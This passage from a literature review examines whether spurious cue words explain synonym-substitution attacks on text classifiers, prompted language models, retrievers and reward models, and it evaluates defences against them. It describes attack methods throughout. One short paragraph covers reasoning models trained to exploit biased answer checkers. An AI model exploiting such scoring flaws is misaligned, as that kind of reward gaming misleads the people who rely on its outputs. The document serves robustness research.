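| BERT, news topics | 19.7% | 33.2% | 65.5% |

Against BERT, counting words achieves a little under 60% of the success rate of PWWS, which uses about 100 to 180 queries per text. Some of this success would occur with any synonyms, but Yuan and colleagues didn't run a random attack for comparison. Jin and colleagues' random version of TextFooler flipped about 21% of BERT's correct answers on film reviews and 14% on news topics, while changing fewer words than Yuan and colleagues' attack (17% and 22% of each text, respectively). Cue words may therefore add a good deal to the success rate on film reviews and not much on news, though the two studies differ in both their synonyms and the number of words changed.

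The PMI attack doesn't separate spurious cues from task-relevant words either. Yuan and colleagues also derived swap rules from the outputs of an ensemble of models, then looked up the PMI of each pair. One rule changes "toilet" to "bathroom". In the training data, "toilet" was associated with negative reviews and "bathroom" with positive ones, surely by accident. Another rule changes "average" to "mediocre", a harsher word, so a good classifier should respond to the change.

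A spurious cue can also help an attack without being replaced. Tung and colleagues describe a review that a classifier labelled positive mainly because of "entertaining" and "unbelievable". When their attack changed "entertaining" to "humorous", the label became negative. According to LIME, the classifier treated "awfully", which was already in the review, as a sign of criticism, although the word can also intensify praise. Once the attack had removed a task-relevant word, this cue determined the label, so examining only the replaced words would miss it.

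The same study gives a rough idea of how often spurious cues dominate a prediction. Three trained annotators judged whether the words that LIME scored highest were sensible reasons for 245 correct predictions by models for six ordinary datasets. They rejected 19 of the 245, or 8%. The A2T attack succeeded on between 15% and 65% of texts from those datasets, so predictions that rest mainly on irrelevant words seem too rare to account for most of its successes. However, a spurious cue could still be decisive in a prediction that rests mostly on good evidence, and the annotators could only judge what LIME showed them.

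None of these studies compares its results with the cue words that Niven and Kao found, but doing so suggests that the two lines of research describe different faults. "Not", "is" and "do" are among the most common words in English, and BERT had many examples from which to learn their link with the label. TextFooler mostly leaves such words alone and inserts words that are rare in the classifier's training data. Relying too much on a familiar word is almost the opposite of failing to handle an unfamiliar one. This is an inference from separate experiments, and it has exceptions, since BERT-Attack uses common substitutes and SNLI's cues include content words such as "sleeping".

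No published study appears to have sorted attacked words into spurious cues and task-relevant words and measured how much each group contributes to the attacks' success. Such a study could start with successful attacks whose altered texts readers still label correctly. Researchers could restore the original words one at a time to find which swaps were necessary for the attack to succeed. For those swaps, they could count how often the old and new words occur with each label, and ask people whether the old word is a good reason for the answer. They would also need the same measurements for words that the attack did not change.

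## Does reducing dependence on cue words make a classifier harder to attack?

If synonym attacks succeed because classifiers depend on spurious cues, a classifier trained to ignore those cues should keep more of its accuracy under attack. To test this, researchers would need to reduce the dependence without training on synonyms, confirm that it had fallen, and run the same attack on the old and new models. Few studies come close to this. Researchers who train against spurious cues usually test their models on new kinds of data rather than against synonym attacks. Those who defend against synonym attacks usually train on synonyms, which could help even if spurious cues aren't the cause of the weakness.

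The closest attempt is *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which attributes the attacks to spurious correlations. In its example, professional critics use more jargon and write harsher reviews, so a classifier learns to treat jargon as a sign of criticism. An attacker can exploit this by adding jargon to a favourable review. The paper's method, CISS, turns a text into a vector, classifies many copies of it with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. The noise is meant to blur features such as style that don't affect the label. On IMDB film reviews, an attack cut an ordinary BERT's accuracy from over 92% to 5.7%, while CISS was still 78.3% accurate under attack.

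However, CISS also trained on the attacker's list of synonyms. The training penalised the model whenever a permitted replacement could move a text's vector further than the noise could cover. This penalty should protect a model whether its weakness came from jargon, rare words or something else. The experiments also don't measure whether CISS relied less on jargon, so their results are consistent with the explanation but don't test it.

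### Editing texts to reverse their labels

Counterfactually augmented data is training data plus copies of its texts that people have edited just enough to reverse the label. Of the 50 invented film reviews that contain "Spielberg", 40 are positive and 10 are negative. If editors reverse the label of each one but keep the name, they add 10 positive and 40 negative reviews. The name is then equally common under both labels and is no longer a cue word.

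"Wonderful" is different because the editors have to replace it or change the words around it. Suppose they make the 40 positive reviews negative by replacing it, and the 10 negative reviews positive by deleting a "not" in front of it. Across the original and edited reviews, the word then occurs in 50 positive and 10 negative reviews, and its PMI with the positive label rises from 0.68 to 0.74.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, applied this to SNLI. Revising only the premise gives the same hypothesis two different labels, so the hypothesis alone can't determine the answer. A model trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 69%, but 44% when they retrained it on the combined original and edited data. (Some of that drop may come from having only 8,300 training examples.)

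They also tested models that saw both sentences. The table shows accuracy on the original test examples and on edited ones.

| Training data | Original examples | Edited examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original and edited | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 64.3% |

Training on edited data improved performance on edited examples more than a 60-fold increase in ordinary data did. But the same editing process produced both the training and test examples, so this doesn't show that the benefit carries over to other changes.

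Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that it often doesn't. Editors change only some of the words that matter. If they keep changing "eating" to "drinking" but never change "two" to "three", "two" becomes equally common under both labels, just as "Spielberg" did. The model then learns to ignore "two", even though it matters to the task. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples, half of which were edits that only inserted words. It scored 79.3% on new edits of that kind. On edits that changed a negation, it scored 55.0%, while a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples scored 69.3%.

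Editing can also strengthen a spurious cue. Negation words were even more strongly associated with contradiction in the edited SNLI data than in the original, probably because adding "not" is an easy edit. On a test that adds the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to MNLI hypotheses, the model trained on edited data scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for the one trained on ordinary data.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, also found that adding counterfactually edited data had no advantage over adding a similar amount of ordinary data. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, generated the edits automatically and raised accuracy on human-written counterfactuals by 12% to 25%.

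These tests either change the correct label, as Niven and Kao's mirrored questions did, or use text from another source, so none of them is a synonym attack.

### Finding spurious words and hiding them

A second approach identifies the spurious words first. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, did this in three steps:

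1. They scored how much each word influenced a BERT classifier, using its attention weights.
2. They compared the scores on two datasets for the same task. "Spielberg" may matter for film reviews but not restaurant reviews, whereas "great" should matter for both.
3. They replaced each remaining candidate with synonyms, and kept it as spurious if this changed the classifier's accuracy enough.

The last step is meant to keep words such as "delicious" from being mistaken for spurious cues when they are relevant to the task but rarely appear in film reviews. It assumes that predictions usually stay the same when a synonym replaces a task-relevant word, but not when one replaces a spurious cue. In one kitchen review, for example, changing "bread" to "loaf" flipped the prediction from negative to positive. This assumption is close to the claim that cue words explain synonym attacks, so the method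 can't independently prove that claim.

Annotators separately judged whether each candidate word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. Among the top 50 candidates from the film reviews in SST-2, the share they judged spurious rose from 4% before the synonym step to 32% after it. On Yelp it rose from 30% to 56%. This is some evidence that words whose replacement disturbs the classifier are more likely to be spurious than the other candidates. But even after the synonym step, about two-thirds of the SST-2 words were not spurious by the annotators' standard.

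Wang and colleagues then hid the confirmed spurious words and retrained the classifiers. In six tests on reviews from another source, accuracy changed by −0.2 to +1.4 points. They also trained a model to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, where the spurious words included "she" and "his". Hiding such words in training cut the gap in accuracy between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, mostly because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%.

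The retrained classifiers weren't attacked with synonyms. Ravuru and Srivastava measured their gains on HANS, which isn't a synonym attack either, and found that the same kind of training didn't help on sentiment classification.

### Training on the attack itself

In adversarial training, researchers attack a model, add the altered texts to its training data with their original labels, retrain it and attack again. When Jin and colleagues did this with TextFooler, BERT's accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 18.7% on the MR film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI.

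Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, explain that adversarial training uses fixed examples, while the attacker searches for new substitutions against the retrained model. They got larger gains from adversarial training than Jin and colleagues did, but BERT still misclassified most texts.

| Defence | Unaltered MR | MR under attack | SST-2 under attack | IMDB under attack | MNLI under attack |
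|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 16.9% | 39.8% | 12.4% | 11.3% |
| Adversarial training | 85.6% | 34.6% | 48.8% | 34.2% | 33.4% |
| SAFER | 79.0% | 55.4% | 75.6% | 88.1% | 54.7% |
| ADFAR | 86.6% | 66.0% | 75.6% | 89.2% | 67.8% |

SAFER averages a model's predictions over many copies of the text with random synonyms swapped in. ADFAR, the method of Bao and colleagues, combines adversarial training with a detector. If the detector flags a text as altered, ADFAR replaces some of its words with common synonyms chosen at random, then classifies it again.

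Random replacement also makes the classifier's confidence vary from one query to the next, which disrupts the attacker's search, as Bao and colleagues intended. Some of ADFAR's gain may therefore come from misleading the attacker rather than from making the classifier less dependent on particular words. An attacker who repeated each query and averaged the results might do better.

### Proving that no synonym will work

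A classifier is certifiably robust on a text if someone can prove that no combination of permitted synonyms changes its answer. Testing every combination is impractical because a text with eight synonyms for each of 20 words has 9²⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁹. Interval bound propagation instead calculates a range that must contain the score of every version.

In the Naive Bayes example, the review had a total score of −0.60, and replacing "certainly" with "definitely" added 0.85. If this is the only permitted change, the score must lie between −0.60 and 0.25. Since that range includes positive scores, the negative label is not guaranteed. If training reduces the difference between the two words' weights to 0.20, the highest possible score is −0.40, which guarantees the negative label.

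The ranges widen at each layer of a deep network, and Zhao and colleagues report that for BERT they become too wide to be useful. CISS avoids this by calculating ranges only for a small network that processes the text before BERT does. It certified correct answers for 90.6% of Yelp reviews and 76.5% of IMDB reviews. The guarantee covers only the listed synonyms, so it depends on how good the list is.

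A 2026 method tries to control how sharply a network responds to changes in its input. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, give this limit on the change in one output:

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

Here δ is the change in the numbers that represent the text. Training penalises both M, the steepest slope of the output anywhere in the permitted range, and T, the greatest curvature, meaning how fast the slope can change.

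The second term doesn't tighten the guarantee. If the slope never exceeds 0.5, changing one input number by 1 can change the output by at most 0.5. With a curvature limit of 0.4, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, a weaker guarantee. Penalising curvature may still make the trained network harder to attack, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

The results of those experiments are hard to interpret. Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a convolutional network sorting Yahoo questions by topic, compared with 67.3% for an earlier version that penalised only slope. The 90.7% is accuracy under one attack, on texts that the network had already classified correctly, so it doesn't prove that no other combination of synonyms would work. The network also got only 63.3% of unaltered texts right, down from 72.6% with ordinary training.

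Multiplying 63.3% by 90.7% suggests that S-GBT classifies about 57% of all texts correctly under attack. The same calculation gives 49% for the earlier version. But every competing method's reported accuracy under attack is lower than its accuracy on unaltered texts, as expected if those figures already count all texts. If they do, the earlier version's 67.3% is better than S-GBT's 57%. The method looks better for a BiLSTM (a network that reads text in both directions) on IMDB, where accuracy on unaltered reviews was 88.4% and at least 85.6% of the correctly classified reviews were still classified correctly under each of three attacks. Bouri and colleagues didn't test BERT.

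### Detecting the replaced words

A detector can look for signs of tampering and leave the classifier unchanged. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ELECTRA, a language model pre-trained to spot words that another model has replaced. ELECTRA picks the five most suspicious words or word pieces. The detector masks them and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its original answer changes by a large amount.

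With the threshold set to flag 10% of unaltered texts by mistake, the detector caught 97.5% to 99.1% of TextFooler's successful attacks on BERT, depending on the dataset. FGWS, which looks for rare words, caught 82% to 85%. A 10% false-alarm rate would be a problem if attacks were uncommon. Among 1,000 texts with 10 attacks, the detector would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 99 unaltered texts. The tests also used attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector.

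RTD-Guard's success provides indirect evidence about why attacks work. Masking a substitute does not restore the original word, so if an attack had succeeded only by removing a cue, the wrong answer should usually remain after masking. But masking typically changed the classifier's confidence much more for altered texts than for ordinary ones. In one example, a sports story misclassified as science and technology went back to "sports" with 98% confidence. This suggests that the inserted words caused much of the error, but it isn't conclusive. Attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so a small disturbance may be enough to change it back.

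### Why the two aims can come apart

Suppose two classifiers each add up the weights of the words in a review and label it negative if the total is below zero. Classifier A ignores spurious cues, and classifier B gives synonyms equal weight.

| Word | Weight in A | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|
| dreadful | −2 | −2 |
| frightful | −0.5 | −2 |
| slow | −1 | −1 |
| lovely | +1 | +1 |
| Spielberg | 0 | +1.5 |

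For the negative review "Spielberg's film is slow", A's total is −1, so it correctly calls the review negative. B's total is +0.5, so it calls the review positive even without an attack.

Both classifiers correctly give "A dreadful film with a lovely score" a total of −1. If an attacker changes "dreadful" to "frightful", A's total rises to +0.5 and its answer flips, while B's total stays at −1. An attack limited to synonyms can't exploit B's reliance on "Spielberg", which has no synonyms. Removing spurious cues therefore left A open to attack through a task-relevant word, while B resists synonym swaps but still relies on a spurious cue.

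Real classifiers can resemble B. Tung and colleagues studied an Amazon review that kept its label after ten synonym replacements, although the classifier relied on irrelevant words. The defence by Hauser and colleagues also worked without any attempt to find spurious cues.

The two aims overlap when synonyms are associated by chance with different labels. In Yuan and colleagues' data, "toilet" was associated more with negative labels and "bathroom" more with positive ones, so training a model to treat them alike would remove a spurious difference that attackers could exploit. But it would not remove a cue that synonyms share. If "nobody" and "no one" are both associated with contradiction, a model can treat them identically and still rely on them too much.

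### When one kind of training harms the other

Training a model to ignore small changes of wording may also make it miss changes that alter the correct answer. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested this on MNLI with two attacks. The synonym attack succeeds if the model changes its answer, while the antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the model keeps its answer. In one example, the antonym attack changed "employers" to "employee" in the hypothesis, and BERT still answered "entailment" with 99.5% confidence.

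| Training | BERT: synonym attack succeeds | BERT: antonym attack succeeds | RoBERTa: synonym attack succeeds | RoBERTa: antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T (adversarial training) | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonym swaps but made both models worse at detecting antonyms. A2T protected less against synonym swaps and had almost no effect on the antonym results, so a defense against synonym swaps doesn't have to make antonym detection worse. SAFER's synonym lists may be partly responsible, because they came from word vectors that place words used in similar contexts close together, and these can include opposites. Training on those lists may have led the models to keep the same prediction when some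 words were replaced with their opposites. The antonym figures are also too high in absolute terms, because swapping in an antonym doesn't always change the correct label.

Another comparison found the same trade-off on a smaller scale. In *CLINE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021) tested FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that makes small changes to word vectors. On SNLI, it raised BERT's accuracy on a fixed set of TextFooler examples from 48.6% to 56.1%, but lowered it from 73.0% to 71.4% on examples that people had edited to change the label. On IMDB, accuracy rose by 3.2 points on the TextFooler examples and fell by 2.1 points on the human-edited ones. The researchers didn't run a new attack against each model, so the gains may overstate the protection FreeLB provides.

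These results show that the models became less sensitive to meaning, but not that they relied more on spurious cues. A model that misses an antonym might be relying on a cue elsewhere in the sentence, or it might treat the two words as similar.

There is less evidence on whether training against spurious cues makes synonym attacks easier. It could, because counterfactual edits teach a model that changing one word may reverse the label, and they can strengthen its reliance on words such as "wonderful" that an attacker can replace. The balanced method in the table suggests that this side effect is avoidable. It trains the model to represent a text and its synonym version similarly, and a text and its antonym version differently. Both attacks then succeeded less often than after ordinary training, though the synonym attack still succeeded more than twice as often as against SAFER. Because the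 method trains on synonyms and antonyms together, its results don't show how antonym examples alone would affect a model's resistance to synonym attacks.

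## Do large language models depend on cue words too?

Most of the evidence about cue words comes from BERT-sized models that researchers fine-tuned on one dataset, and the fine-tuning could have taught them that dataset's cues. A large language model usually classifies from a prompt instead. The user asks something like "Is this review positive or negative?", pastes in the review and reads the label from the reply. This doesn't change the model's parameters, and there may be no training set that ties "Spielberg" to praise.

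Cue words can still reach the model by other routes. If a prompt includes a few labelled examples, a word in them may correlate with one label. Pre-training text has its own correlations. After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model to follow instructions and then reward it for answers that people or a scoring program prefer. Either step can favour a feature that has little to do with the quality of the answer.

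Early results suggested that prompting avoids some of the faults of fine-tuning. Du and colleagues' survey of shortcut learning describes a study in which RoBERTa-Large labelled NLI pairs from a prompt. The model resisted the word-overlap rule at first, but began to follow it as researchers fine-tuned the model on more labelled pairs. GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, did slightly worse than fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on standard test sets, but better in most tests on harder data such as HANS. It still did much better on HANS examples where word overlap gives the right answer than on those where it gives the wrong one. GPT-3 also favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt or in its pre-training text, regardless of the input.

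### Planting a cue in the prompt

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested whether a model picks up a cue from the prompt alone. Each prompt contained four labelled reviews, and every review with one of the labels ended in a trigger, such as the word "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut". They added the same trigger to test reviews with the other label. A model that ignored the trigger would lose no accuracy. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on film reviews (SST-2) and product reviews (CR).

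| Model | SST-2 accuracy | Word | Sentence | CR accuracy | Word | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 50.2% | −0.2 | −4.1 | 52.4% | −2.0 | −42.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 63.3% | −51.1 | −48.1 | 60.0% | −8.6 | −49.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1% | −5.8 | −21.8 | 90.1% | −7.8 | −49.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1% | −0.8 | −27.4 | 89.3% | −3.8 | −58.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5% | −8.5 | −23.6 | 89.0% | −5.4 | −49.2 |
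| OPT-13B | 96.0% | −20.6 | −33.7 | 92.3% | −24.4 | −34.6 |

In the controls, putting the trigger only in the prompt changed accuracy by at most 6.4 points, and putting it only in the test reviews changed it by less than 4. The large drops in accuracy therefore come from the link between the trigger and the label.

In prompts with eight examples, adding the trigger to just one of them did more damage than adding it to four. The models used the trigger even though sentiment explained the labels better. With four examples, using the trigger was arguably not a mistake, since it fits the labels as well as the sentiment does.

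Tang and colleagues also conclude that larger models rely on the cue more. The word-trigger results partly support this, because OPT-13B lost more performance than the smaller OPT models on both datasets in the table. The sentence-trigger results don't, because on product reviews OPT-13B lost the least of all six models, even less than the smallest GPT-2, which started close to chance.

*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys similar work that followed. GPT-2 and OPT are far weaker than the models of 2026, so these scores are out of date, but the same design would work just as well on a current model.

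### Cues from later training

Instruction tuning can teach a model cues that aren't words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sentence patterns (sequences of parts of speech). They built 21,606 training sentences about pairs such as Paris and France, and gave each kind of fact, such as country, genre or occupation, its own pattern. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, and measured how often each completed the pairs correctly.

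| OLMo-2 Instruct | Usual pattern | Same pattern, synonyms | Same pattern, antonyms | Another fact's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93% | 91% | 90% | 42% |
| 7B | 92% | 91% | 90% | 51% |
| 13B | 94% | 93% | 93% | 40% |

Replacing words with synonyms made almost no difference, while changing the pattern reduced the models' correct answers by about half. The largest model did no better than the smallest. A model can thus depend heavily on a cue that a synonym attack would leave in place.

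The test makes the fault look worse than it is, though. The sentences say only that two things are connected, in phrases such as "a fundamental association with", without saying what the connection is. Apart from the subject, the pattern was the only sign of which fact the sentence was about, so a sensible learner would have used it too. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to use such a cue, but not that the models used it instead of better evidence.

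Results for existing models are weaker. On a version of SNLI, switching to another task's pattern lowered OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 61% to 46% when the prompt used synonyms, but Llama-4-Maverick's only from 84% to 81%.

Reinforcement learning can also introduce cues. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding answers that pass a program's check. If the checker has a systematic bias, training rewards whatever exploits it. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts reasoning as a shortcut if its answer passes the biased checker but fails an unbiased one. If the prompt contains a hint, the reasoning counts as a shortcut when removing the hint turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Both definitions depend on removing the cue, because the written reasoning can look plausible whether or not it is a shortcut.

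### The car-wash question

The best recent test of current models concerns everyday advice. In February 2026, people on social media began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. The short distance is a cue in a broader sense than a cue word. It is relevant because people usually walk 50 metres, but here the unstated need to bring the car overrides it.

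Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how the two combine in seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They varied the distance d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where no car is needed. A positive score means that the model prefers walking. If a model had fully taken in that the car must come along, its car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance and hardly vary. What they found was closer to

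s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ

where δ is a roughly constant shift towards driving, between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model. Six of the seven models preferred walking at short range, and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly, but only because its score for walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away was already low, at +0.9. A shift of −2.5 was therefore enough to bring its car-wash score down to about −1.6. Its answer still depended on distance in the same way as the other models' answers.

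A model could also get the car-wash question right by always recommending the car. To catch this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right answer. In one pair, the edit changes a couch to a lamp. Their measure, selectivity, is

S = p(choose the demanding option, requirement present) − p(choose it, requirement absent)

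A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. Niven and Kao's mirrored questions work similarly, since a model that ignored the claim could not do well on both versions. The table shows eight of the ten models.

| Model | Chooses it when required | Chooses it when not required | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.843 |
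| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |

The human figure somewhat overstates human performance, because the same ratings were used to choose which questions to keep. The models are versions available in July 2026, and newer ones have come out since.

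The strongest models rarely missed a requirement and more often acted on one that wasn't there. The exception was questions like the original, in which an object has to be at the destination. The ten models answered these correctly only 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving 46% of the time on average.

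A separate set of 500 prompts gives more direct evidence that the cue itself matters. For 19 scenarios, Li and colleagues wrote versions with a strong, a medium and a weak cue. Average accuracy over 14 models rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the cue weakened. None of this is much evidence about synonym attacks, however, because replacing "metres" with another word for the same unit would leave the distance, and so the cue, unchanged.

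### Do larger models and reasoning models depend on cues less?

Larger models don't reliably depend less on cue words. Du and colleagues report that the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa performed better on unfamiliar data than the smaller versions. In the car-wash test, however, all four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, preferred walking, and the strength of that preference didn't rise or fall steadily with size across the seven models. One well-known question is also a poor guide to how much a model depends on cues. GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven to get the original question right, but it had the lowest accuracy of 14 models (70.6%) on the broader set of prompts where a hidden requirement applied.

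Reasoning models do well in the table, with DeepSeek R1 in second place. But every model ran with its default reasoning settings, so the ranking doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between models. Li and colleagues tested reasoning instructions more directly by adding them to the prompts of four models. Asking for step-by-step thinking changed selectivity by a negligible amount, between −0.013 and +0.009. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for reaching the goal lowered its selectivity by 0.044, because it then found requirements where there were none.

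Only one of the 12 combinations in the main comparison produced a statistically reliable gain. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.041. Asking R1 to imagine that the main resource was missing cut its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, so an instruction about what to consider can evidently become a cue itself.

### Synonym attacks on prompted models

Word substitution still works on prompted models. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) attacked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B without access to their probabilities. Their attack asks the model for several guesses at the label and its confidence in each, from "Lowest" to "Highest", and combines the replies into a score. It picks up to five words at random, tries synonyms for each, and keeps a replacement if it lowers the score of the current answer.

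| Dataset | Llama-3-8B before and after | Mistral-7B before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.6% → 72.7% | 87.9% → 71.8% |
| AG News (news topics) | 61.6% → 43.1% | 66.0% → 40.8% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 60.2% → 32.7% | 59.9% → 36.2% |

These losses are smaller than those TextFooler causes in BERT, but that doesn't show that the models are sturdier, because this attack is limited to five randomly chosen words and TextFooler isn't. The models were also already unsure on StrategyQA before the attack, and guessing would get about half of its questions right.

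One of their examples fits the cue-word explanation badly. Llama-3 correctly labelled as positive a review that called a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". Changing "refreshingly" to "blithely" and "look" to "heed" made the label negative, with a score of 0.78. The attack then changed "fanciful" to "awesome" and "humor" to "fun", and the negative score rose to 0.97. As in BAE's example with "lovely" and "pleasant", adding words of praise made the result more negative, so the garbled sentence may have mattered more than the labels those words usually go with. This is a single example, and scores based on a model's stated confidence are rough.

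Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with an attack that uses a small surrogate model trained on 50 texts. The table gives the share of texts whose label changed.

| | GPT-4o, emotions | GPT-4.1, emotions | GPT-4o, film reviews | GPT-4.1, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40.8% | 50.3% | 32.0% | 50.8% |
| One attempt, text paraphrased first | 21.4% | 36.0% | 26.5% | 44.3% |
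| Best of five attempts | 63.7% | 75.2% | 56.1% | 80.7% |

GPT-4.1, the newer model, was easier to fool with this attack in every column, though several older attacks did slightly better against GPT-4o. The figures for two older attacks on GPT-4.1 are identical for both datasets, which is probably a copying error. The second row gives results when GPT-4o rewrote each altered text before it reached the target model. This stopped nearly half of the successful attacks on GPT-4o for emotions, but only about an eighth of those on GPT-4.1 for film reviews.

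These figures are hard to interpret because there is no control for how often a model changes its label after a harmless rewording. A prompted model choosing among six emotions or five grades of sentiment may do this. If it did so 10% of the time, and the five attempts were independent, at least one attempt would change the label in 41% of texts, even if the attacker had no skill. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a test of a decision model called Jev, addresses this by measuring how much the answers vary without an attack and attacking only questions that the model gets right. It reports that synonym swaps and other classic edits to a single text "barely move" Jev.

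Comparing prompted and fine-tuned models gives more direct evidence about cue words. *PivotAttack* (2026), which allows 100 queries per text, changed the answers of a prompted Qwen2.5 on 93.5% of Yahoo texts while altering 1.1% of the words. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, it succeeded 9.7% of the time. The datasets differ, so the gap between these numbers is weak evidence, but the paper also describes a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 as robust. If synonym attacks worked mainly through cue words that a model learned from its training set, a model without that training should be harder to fool, but the prompted model seems to have been easier to fool. Prompted models may be less certain about the boundaries between labels, especially when topics overlap.

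Synonyms also disrupt language models when they are predicting text rather than classifying it. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced words in Wikipedia text and measured the average loss per token, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. The table gives results for the smallest GPT-2, with each loss converted into the typical probability of the correct token.

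| Text | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.92 | 1 in 50 |
| 30% synonym substitution | 5.43 | 1 in 230 |
| 30% random-word substitution | 7.38 | 1 in 1,600 |

This task has no labels and therefore no cue words, yet replacing words with synonyms makes the model's predictions much worse. Some of this effect probably comes from the synonyms being harder to predict than the original words, and some must come from WordNet synonyms that match the wrong sense of a word.

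Chan and colleagues also compared replacements chosen by gradient with random ones at the same positions. When they changed up to 5% of tokens, the chosen replacements raised the loss by 0.53 to 0.65 more than the random ones did in all six models tested. Larger models predicted the text better overall, but this difference was about the same across model sizes. All six models are small (four sizes of GPT-2, and Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters), so the pattern may not hold for much larger ones.

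### Models that score text

Some language models give a text a score instead of a label. These include reward models, retrievers (which find passages for a search query) and rerankers (which put those passages in order). Cues are especially harmful here, because writers have a reason to include anything that raises the score, even if it doesn't improve the text. The stock phrases that Ravuru and Srivastava found in reward data for maths answers may be such cues.

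Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked all three types. They used a second language model to propose plausible word swaps in an irrelevant passage or a rejected answer, and kept the swaps that raised the text's score. The attack succeeded if the bad text scored higher than the good one within 512 steps. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good text and checked whether the score went up. The table compares ordinary training with a method that combines four kinds of adversarial training.

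| Model | Training | Word swaps succeed | Average steps | Unrelated sentence raises score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever (BERT-base) | Ordinary | 100% | 34 | 31.2% |
| Retriever (BERT-base) | Combined | 100% | 44 | 10.4% |
| Reranker (Qwen3-0.6B) | Ordinary | 93.8% | 88 | 21.1% |
| Reranker (Qwen3-0.6B) | Combined | 92.4% | 116 | 0.3% |
| Reward model (Llama-3.2-3B) | Ordinary | 99.3% | 49 | 2.3% |
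| Reward model (Llama-3.2-3B) | Combined | 97.0% | 83 | 0.03% |

The reward model rarely preferred an answer containing an irrelevant sentence, but an attacker with enough time could nearly always make a rejected answer score higher than the better one. Training slowed the attack but seldom prevented it. These aren't synonym attacks in the usual sense, because they don't have to preserve meaning and dozens of swaps can make a text quite different. They also don't show which words raised the score or whether those words were cues in the training data.

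Training against one attack often didn't protect against another. Training the reranker on inserted sentences almost eliminated its weakness to them, but made it slightly easier to fool with word swaps (83 steps instead of 88). In the reward model, the same training helped against both. Teaching models to give paraphrases similar scores had little effect on word swaps in the retriever and reranker. It helped modestly in the reward model, where the average rose from 49 steps to 61. If these attacks worked mainly by exploiting different scores for words with the same meaning, paraphrase training should have helped more.

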